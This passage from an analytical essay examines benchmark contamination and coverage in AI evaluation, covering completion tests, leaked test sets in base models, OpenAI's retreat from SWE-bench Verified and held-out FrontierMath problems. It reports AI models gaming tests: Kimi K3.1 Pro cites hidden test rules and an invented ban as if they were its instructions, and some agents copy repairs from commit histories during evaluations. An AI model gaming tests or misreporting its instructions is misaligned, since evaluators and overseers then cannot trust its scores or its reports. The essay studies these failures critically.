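But if a developer trained on a million look-alikes, the model would have similarly low loss on the real problems and the new imitations, so the test would detect nothing. The comparison controls for familiarity with the benchmark's style, which is what an investigator of premise 4 wants to measure.

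Unusual confidence has a similar weakness, because a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9% may have memorized it, or the problem may be easy for it. These methods also need the model's probabilities for the tokens in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide them.

### Completing a test item from its first half

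A tester who can only send prompts can give the model the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. If the second half contains arbitrary details, such as names and numbers, an exact match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the item before. Golchin and Surdeanu developed this approach in *Time Travel in LLMs* (2024), and told the model which dataset the item came from to help it recall the text. However, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* points out that the model can sometimes guess the second half from the first.

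Benchmark makers still use completion tests to argue that a new benchmark is uncontaminated. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check chip designs, hid two passages in each of 60 task specifications and asked four models to restore them. Few of the 480 answers matched the original exactly, and *DVBench* concludes that the risk of substantial contamination is low. That is reasonable for the wording of the specifications, but a model trained on a thousand similar chip specifications would also have failed to restore the exact words.

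Developers may have trained chat models to decline to recite long texts or to answer in their own words, so if a chat model fails to complete a benchmark item, the item may still have been in its training data.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

A completion test helped explain a strange result from 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on math problems. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test, rose by about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers and by about 21 points when they gave rewards at random.

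Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned new mathematics from them. The same training did little for Llama and Olmo 2 models. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had strengthened a behavior Qwen2.5-Math already had. The model often reasoned by writing Python code it couldn't run, and its answers were more accurate when it did. The share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training.

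*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed memorization as another explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's rate was zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model, but random rewards did not.

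Both explanations could be true, since reinforcement learning could have strengthened both the coding habit and the recall of answers. Under either one, a large part of the apparent gain in reasoning came from something the model could already do. Many studies at the time tested new reinforcement learning methods only on Qwen models, so any of the gains they reported could have come from this effect rather than from the method.

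Olmo 3's developers used this result to check their own data. They trained their base model with random rewards and found no improvement on math benchmarks, which suggests that the model had few memorized answers for the training to bring out. Because the corpus is public, others can search it directly and compare what they find with this result. Spiesberger and colleagues searched it and found semantic duplicates of programming exercises and competition problems, so a model can pass the random-reward check and still have trained on near-copies of other tests.

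### Reinforcement learning leaves fewer traces

Most detection methods test whether a model has memorized a text, but reinforcement learning directly teaches a model very little text. It uses each problem only as a prompt and doesn't reward the model for predicting the problem's wording. A developer could train a model this way on a test item hundreds of times, and the model might still be unable to complete the item's second sentence.

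*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors did little better than chance on problems a model had met only during reinforcement learning. The researchers got better results by asking the model to criticize its first solution and try another. After reinforcement learning, a model tends to settle on one way of solving a familiar problem, so if the second attempt closely followed the first, the problem was more likely to have been in the training data. A model might also repeat itself because a problem has only one natural solution, so the method can't prove that the model was trained on it.

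Later reinforcement learning can also make it harder to detect test items that leaked into earlier training stages. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on test items and confirmed that standard detectors could identify the contamination. A short period of reinforcement learning then removed most of the signal, while the inflated scores largely remained. Since frontier developers use a great deal of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, a clean result from one of these detectors is weak evidence that a finished reasoning model wasn't trained on test items.

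### Letting a base model keep writing

Traces are easier to find in a base model, which has been through pretraining but not the later stages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, tested four recent Chinese base models whose weights are public but whose training data are not.

The method starts from an ordinary evaluation, in which the tester gives the model several solved examples followed by a test question. After answering, a base model often continues with more questions in the same format. The team switched off the settings that normally end the output and let the models generate text up to a length limit. If a model produced other items from the same test set that weren't in the prompt, those items were almost certainly in its training data.

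ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, did this very often. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its description and official solution. Problem 67 included the original's misspelling, "examble". After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it produced 15 more questions, 14 of which exactly matched ones in the test.

The team counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but didn't count a paraphrase or a different program that does the same job as a leak. The table shows the share of items leaked on three of the 20 benchmarks, and each model's average over all 20. The Anti-Hack average counts every leaked item as wrong, even if the model answered it correctly.

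| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is very strong evidence that its training data contained large parts of several test sets, though it doesn't show whether Baidu included them on purpose. HumanEval, for example, has been on the public web since 2021, so a crawl with weak filters would collect many copies.

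The Anti-Hack score is a poor estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak, because it counts every leaked item as a failure. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.7, though a modern model can almost certainly solve more than 4% of short Python exercises. A fairer comparison would use ERNIE's accuracy on only the items that did not leak, which can be calculated from the published figures.

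| Benchmark | ERNIE's full score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items not found to have leaked | The other three models' full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 88 to 96 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 72 to 85 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 48 to 51 |

On GPQA, the hard science test, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the leaked questions and 50% of the rest. The 50% is no better than its rivals scored, so its lead there seems to have come from the leak. Without the leak, it would probably have scored about as well as the others or slightly better on the two easier tests. Its scores on the remaining questions may still be too high, because the method may have missed some leaked ones.

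A score of zero in this test doesn't prove that the data were clean, as the paper acknowledges. The strict rule can also miss a leak. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough grading, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions, but only 6.1% counted as full matches because the reference solutions can differ between versions of the dataset. The rule can also produce false alarms on WinoGrande, where sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model given one can easily write the other, and all four models "leaked" between 12% and 15%. The team didn't count those figures as evidence of leakage, but the Anti-Hack averages still include them.

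For premise 4, the method has two larger limits. It detects only exact leakage, so a model trained on paraphrases or look-alikes would pass. It also requires a base model that the tester can run without restrictions, and the leading closed labs don't offer that for their current models.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Agents can provide a different kind of evidence because they write out their reasoning at length. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command-line task, then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, found that in 23.3% of its attempts at the benchmark, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task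 to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the main measurement on version 4.0 of the benchmark. An AI judge found at least one unexplained rule in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. The team then wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions, and found such rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. On a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact note range that the hidden test allowed for each voice.

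The model may have guessed some of these rules. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices in a choir, so a well-read model might have produced them without having seen the test. Kimi models also often refer to graders. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio searched 2,544 of K3's runs for keywords and found references to the evaluation in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Grok 4.5. K3 speculated about graders even in tasks that had none. A model that does this often will sometimes guess a hidden rule correctly.

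However, guessing doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro kept to a rule after the task contradicted it. It also doesn't explain the large difference from K3, which had the same focus on graders but rarely stated hidden rules. Another case from the replication also looks more like recall than guessing. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction for physical reasons, then rejected it because its instructions supposedly forbade it. They contained no such ban, and its submitted answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepted.

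The difference between the two models also suggests when the leak happened. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of task. K3.1 Pro may have learned the rules during that stage, perhaps from practice tasks built from the benchmark. Or both models may have learned them in pretraining, with the later stage making K3.1 Pro more likely to use them. K3's six cases somewhat support the second possibility.

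The tests could have entered Moonshot's training data without Moonshot seeking them out, because they are public, even though the agent can't see them during a task. Terminal-Bench develops its tasks and grading programs in the open, and its maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on version 4.0. If every attempt with a recalled rule had passed only because of that rule, recall would account for about 14 points of the score by the replication's count, or 23 by the original count. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that remembers a rule may still fail the task or might have passed without it. But neither count includes rules the model used without mentioning.

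Reading transcripts is one of the few methods that also works on closed models, if the company lets testers see the reasoning. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses an AI judge to rate leaked information from 0 to 3, with instructions to give at least a 1 whenever a model seems to know the exact question and solution from training. The ratings help find suspicious cases, which people then have to check.

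### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public evidence about closed models comes from OpenAI, one of their developers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and its scores were a standard part of model announcements for about a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting those scores.

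One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function to have a specific name that was not in the bug report. Others checked whether the programmer had fixed bugs that were not in the report. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer working only from the bug reports would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

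These faults increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the name that the test requires. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework that had the bug.

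OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. For each problem, GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. In the strongest cases, a second AI judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the bug's description and the exact fix, including the line numbers.

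This is good evidence that the training data for all three companies' models included some of the problems or their solutions. It doesn't show that the companies trained on the benchmark itself, because the repairs are part of popular open-source projects, and any developer that wants a good programming model will train on those projects. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the repair had deleted, so it may have memorized an old version of the program and inferred the change.

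OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". Its post gives examples but doesn't include the number of problems on which each model showed strong contamination, or how many points of any score came from memory. Exposure could therefore explain a large or a small part of the rise. Still, the general verdict is widely shared, and Epoch AI now labels its page for the benchmark "Flawed".

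As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete repair. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew the recommendation on July 8, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the repairs from the projects' commit histories. A table of scores doesn't show whether a model looked up a repair during the test or learned it from training data.

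### Why developers keep their data private

Developers have commercial reasons, unrelated to benchmarks, to keep their training data secret. How a lab chooses and prepares its data is one of the main things that distinguish its models from other labs' models, and a competitor could copy published methods within months. xAI made this argument at the end of 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013 on the grounds that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

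Copyright is at least as strong a motive for keeping a corpus closed. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that publishes a searchable corpus gives potential plaintiffs a list of what it copied. The Olmo team can be more open because it works for a nonprofit and uses data that are already public.

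Publishing the details of decontamination filters could also make them easier to evade. If data suppliers know that a filter removes documents sharing 50 characters with a test item, they can reword test items until no match of that length remains. Stricter filters may not solve this. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that training examples generated from test items still raised scores after a filter had removed those most similar to the originals. But this objection applies much less to disclosing which benchmarks a developer imitated in its synthetic data than to disclosing a filter's exact settings.

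Deducting leaderboard points for every leak that outsiders find would also be unfair to companies that release their data or base models. We know that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained ZebraLogic puzzles because its developers published the data, and that ERNIE can reproduce HumanEval from memory because Baidu released a base model. Outsiders can't check a company that releases neither in the same way. The deductions would therefore reward secrecy and might lead Baidu and others to stop releasing base models. The Anti-Hack ranking would have this weakness if anyone extended it to closed models, which would keep their full scores for lack of evidence.

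An auditor could avoid some of these problems by searching a closed corpus on the company's own computers and publishing only the number of near-copies and look-alikes for each benchmark. That would keep the training recipe secret and wouldn't give plaintiffs a list of works. The audit would still require the company's consent, and someone would have to decide how similar a problem must be to count.

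## How closed models do on altered, new and hidden problems

Outsiders can also change the test without a company's consent or access to its training data. If coverage explains most of a model's score, the score should fall when someone alters familiar problems, writes new ones after training ended, or keeps the test problems hidden. In the formula from the second section, each change should lower c, the share of problem kinds that training covered, and move the score toward b, the accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. But a hidden or newly written problem may still resemble thousands of problems in the training data. Altering what a problem demands removes more of the benefit of practice, but it may also make the problem harder for everyone.

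### Familiar problems with changed details

Two 2024 studies popularized this kind of test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues, introduced GSM1k, a set of new human-written problems that people solve about as often as those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading closed models of the time hardly dropped. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, used templates to change the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Models generally did somewhat worse on these versions, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total.

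By late 2026, the best models were much steadier on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, grouped into families of four related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

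Most of that fall is what we would expect if errors were independent. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time would then get four in a row right 0.97^4, or 88.5%, of the time. These figures therefore give little reason to think that the best models can solve one variant of a problem but not another. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

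Larger alterations have lowered scores more. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 lost about 13. In some wrong answers, the models applied the old method to the changed problem, which suggests they were using it out of habit. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the changed problems may require more difficult mathematics.

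### MaxxBench and other altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the same idea to coding agents. It builds on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects involved, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

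*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models from Chinese developers that keep their training data private.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

The drops are probably not noise. They are about 2 and 2.5 standard errors, even if we count each task as one observation and ignore that both versions share the same tasks.

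It is less clear whether they measure coverage, because the replication includes no check that the altered tasks are as hard as the originals. An altered task may add a requirement. If each model met that requirement about four times in five, independently of the rest of the task, both scores would fall by roughly the amounts in the table. The two models also kept almost the same share of their scores, although Kimi K3.1 Pro is the one that recalled hidden test rules from Terminal-Bench (see the previous section). A general increase in difficulty would explain that similarity more easily than heavy memorization by one model.

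On the other hand, a rule about lowercase filenames is trivial for a programmer. An agent that can write hundreds of lines of working code should follow it nearly every time, unless practice has taught it to produce a particular solution regardless of the instructions. If results for each type of alteration showed that the losses were concentrated in trivial changes, habit would be the better explanation. Human completion times for both versions would also help test this, as would scores from a capable model that finished training before DeepSWE existed.

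*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps each task's request the same and changes only the starting point. In its 111 tasks, drawn from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, the tested agent starts from work that an earlier agent wrongly submitted as complete. A memorized solution that begins from a clean start should be less useful there. But finding faults in someone else's code is a different task from writing one's own, so a drop in scores on this benchmark wouldn't by itself be evidence of synthetic-data coverage.

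The replication of MaxxBench included no American models. The closest comparison for those models is between two versions of FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
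| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition deliberately made the new version harder. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its grading is stricter, so every score should have fallen. But six models that scored within 8 points of each other on the old version were almost 22 points apart on the new one. Some developers may have tuned their models to tasks like the old ones, or the old version may have had too few large tasks to show which models can handle them.

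Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost only 9.1 and 10.5 points on the new version, and its harder tasks must account for some of that. Preparation specific to the old version could therefore have added only the remainder to their old scores. The comparison doesn't limit how much they could have gained from practice that helps with both versions, which share a general design.

### Contests held after training ended

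Mathematics olympiads supply new problems every year, and their organizers try to keep the difficulty steady. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, therefore runs models on competitions soon after the problems become public. This rules out training on copies of the problems but not on similar ones. When the February 2025 AIME appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research searched the web and found near-matches for several of its problems on older question-and-answer pages.

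Problems that require a full proof are harder to match in this way. In spring 2025, the MathArena team gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the others earned less than 5%. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Kelly and colleagues note that Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students.

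The following year's USAMO took place in March 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released in February. Neither model could have trained on the problems, so leaked answers can't explain why one scored more than twice as high as the other.

More practice could explain these results. Olympiad problems have a recognizable style, and decades of past papers are available with full solutions. A developer can use them as seeds for a million new problems. In the formula, a new olympiad has almost no exact leakage but may still have a high c. The results are strong evidence that the models did not memorize the answers, but fairly weak evidence about how a model would perform on an unfamiliar kind of mathematics.

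### Open problems that AI has solved

An open research problem guards against leaked answers better than a new contest does, because nobody has solved it yet. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

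The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the formulas, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials reverses the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, one computes the determinant and confirms that two different points land in the same place, which makes the map impossible to reverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is quick and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

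Tao's second remark matters for the coverage argument. Blind search probably couldn't have found the counterexample, so the model must have had some way to tell promising candidates from hopeless ones. If blind search could have found it, the result would mostly show how much computing power was used. The model no doubt learned many of the ideas behind its search in training, but not the counterexample itself.

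It is still worth checking that an answer is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. That mistake is much less likely with the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, which are so well known that specialists would have heard of an earlier solution.

These results refute the strongest version of the coverage argument, that a model can only return answers from its training data or close variants of them. At least in mathematics, b is above zero on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The results also make it harder to dismiss high scores on mathematics benchmarks as an illusion, because a model that can disprove a conjecture of Erdős can presumably solve many textbook problems it hasn't seen.

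A weaker version of the coverage explanation is still consistent with these results. Both problems belong to fields with a large literature, and a computer or a few experts can check the answers, so they meet the two conditions that *ARC-AGI-3* sets for automating a domain. The results don't show how the same models would do in domains that don't meet those conditions.

Reports of famous successes also usually leave out the number of failures. If a company tries a thousand open problems and announces the ten it solves, we learn that b is positive but not how large it is. A list of problems chosen in advance, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, would give a success rate.

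### FrontierMath and its held-out problems

The main FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, consists of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for it. The answers are known but mostly secret, and a program can check them. The leading models solved less than 2% of the problems at first. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%.

On the day of that announcement, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later explained that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI apologized for not being more open and said it was preparing 50 more problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

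When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and of the problem set, and probably more computation per problem. Many people still took the gap as a sign of cheating.

A better check compares scores on problems OpenAI could see with scores on those it couldn't. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out ones (50%). If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the 28. The held-out problems were probably easier by chance, which could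 hide a small advantage from access to the solutions, but a large advantage would be hard to reconcile with these results.

Scores then rose quickly from about 5%, the best result when Tier 4 launched. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

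A score of 97.6% on 40 to 50 problems means about one failure, which leaves almost no room for a gap between the two groups. If the revised tier kept a similar number of held-out problems, GPT-6 Astra solved about 19 out of 20 of them without its developer having had the solutions, even if the one failure was in that group. Access to the other solutions therefore can't account for most of the rise.

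Look-alike data might account for more of the rise in scores. A developer that has read 28 research-level problems with solutions knows the format, the usual length of the calculations and the fields involved, and could commission or generate thousands of similar problems. Other developers can learn much of this from the published samples. But problems at this level are expensive to write, and the generators described in the third section need a model that can at least sometimes solve what it generates. A model must therefore already be good at research-level mathematics before it can help produce dense practice for Tier 4, so coverage could have sped up the rise but could not have started it.

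### Paid work and private code

FrontierMath's answers are easy to check, which makes reinforcement learning practical, but a client has to look at freelance work to judge it. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and keeps all but a few of them private. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find an agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

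This gain is harder to explain by the generate, solve, verify and train loop than a gain on grid puzzles, because no simple program can check whether an animation is good. Targeted practice could still produce it, since a developer can hire freelancers to write projects and grading criteria in the same fields and use a second model as the judge. Better software for handling images, sound and long tasks would also raise the score without any change in reasoning.

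The same announcement lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, weeks after the model had saturated Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. The contrast shows that a near-perfect score in a field with checkable answers is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. It doesn't show that the model's mathematical ability is shallow, since a person who could solve nearly all the Tier 4 problems might also be a poor animator.

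Private software falls between these cases, because programs can check much of it but the code isn't on the web. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from production code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts. Tasks such as correcting a billing system depend on one business's own rules, so they come closer than most benchmarks to Sutton's example of a new employee learning how a company works. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and without matched public tasks we can't tell how much of the failure rate comes from unfamiliar code rather than difficulty.

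Coding scores can also shift because some tests require names or file paths missing from the task description. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found at least one such test in 25 of 98 graded milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark. Units of code that depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units that didn't. Such tests favor an agent that remembers the original project, as in SWE-bench Verified.

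A model might therefore do worse on private code because it lacks this help from memory, even if it reasons just as well. It might also do better if the private benchmark has fairer tests. Ding found almost no such gaps in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them together with the tests. Removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone changed individual scores but left the models' ranking largely intact, which suggests that the problem affects the size of the differences between models more than their direction.

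### A test for gaming across many benchmarks

All these comparisons involve one benchmark at a time. If developers prepare their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look better on those than on benchmarks the developers ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts AI models and benchmarks on the same scale:

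```
score = σ( slope × (capability − difficulty) )
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each AI model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. If the capability equals the difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score is 62% if the slope is 1 and the capability is half a unit above the difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the capability of the leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year.

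For the gaming test, they called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published its own score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. This left 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one shared benchmark in both fits, and they repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

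Models were 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the average rate. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. Depending on the shared benchmark, 10% to 37% of these divisions produced a gap at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant.

This is some evidence against very large gains from gaming, but the test would probably miss moderate ones. It covers few benchmarks, and whether a developer published a score on a benchmark is only a rough sign of whether it prepared for that benchmark. Look-alike data may also raise scores in both groups, since an agent trained for one kind of coding benchmark will usually improve on others.

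The method also can't detect practice that helps every model equally. If practice raises every model on an advertised benchmark by the same amount on the capability scale, the fit gives the benchmark a lower difficulty and leaves the capabilities unchanged, so no gap appears. That may be why the result looks so different from that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that equal practice erased the newer models' lead. Google DeepMind, which develops some of these models, funded the work of Ho and colleagues, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the test with newer data.

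### Why one common factor fits both explanations

A second statistical pattern looks at first like direct support for general reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and found that two numbers per model are enough to predict most of them. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the approximation is

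```
score of model m on benchmark b ≈ p_m × u_b + q_m × v_b
```

The values p and q depend on the model, and the weights u and v depend on the benchmark. A table that fits this formula exactly is called a rank-2 matrix. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's complete blocks of scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models. When they hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores.

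The method also worked on new models. For each of 27 releases, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores using only data from before the model came out and five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. If a developer had prepared a model for a few famous tests and neglected the rest, its scores on those tests should have predicted the others badly. However, an error of 4 or 5 points is large enough to hide a good deal of tuning on any single benchmark, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can show whether a model has seen the test data before.

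The second factor exists because models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two recent models using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. It reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167. These differences are small compared with the progress that both models share.

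That shared progress could come from better reasoning, but broad coverage would also produce it. Suppose two developers each have a model with coverage of 0.3 on every benchmark, 85% accuracy on covered problems and 20% on the rest, for a score of about 40%. The first developer improves its model's reasoning until accuracy on unfamiliar problems reaches 60%. The second leaves its model's reasoning unchanged and generates practice material for every benchmark, which raises coverage to 0.73. Both models now score about 68% on every benchmark. In either case, a table of results would show one strong common factor, and scores on one benchmark would predict scores on the next equally well.

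Real developers have every reason to act like both at once, since the money that pays for better training methods also pays for more data and environments. Adding more benchmarks of the familiar kinds to the table won't separate the two effects. A benchmark that neither developer had covered at all would separate them, because the first model would score 60% on it and the second 20%.

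## What closed models' ARC-AGI scores show

After concluding that coverage had helped leading models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, as a benchmark that no developer had covered. The Foundation has tested closed models on all three, so we can examine its evidence for that conclusion and see how the models did on a less familiar benchmark.

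### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

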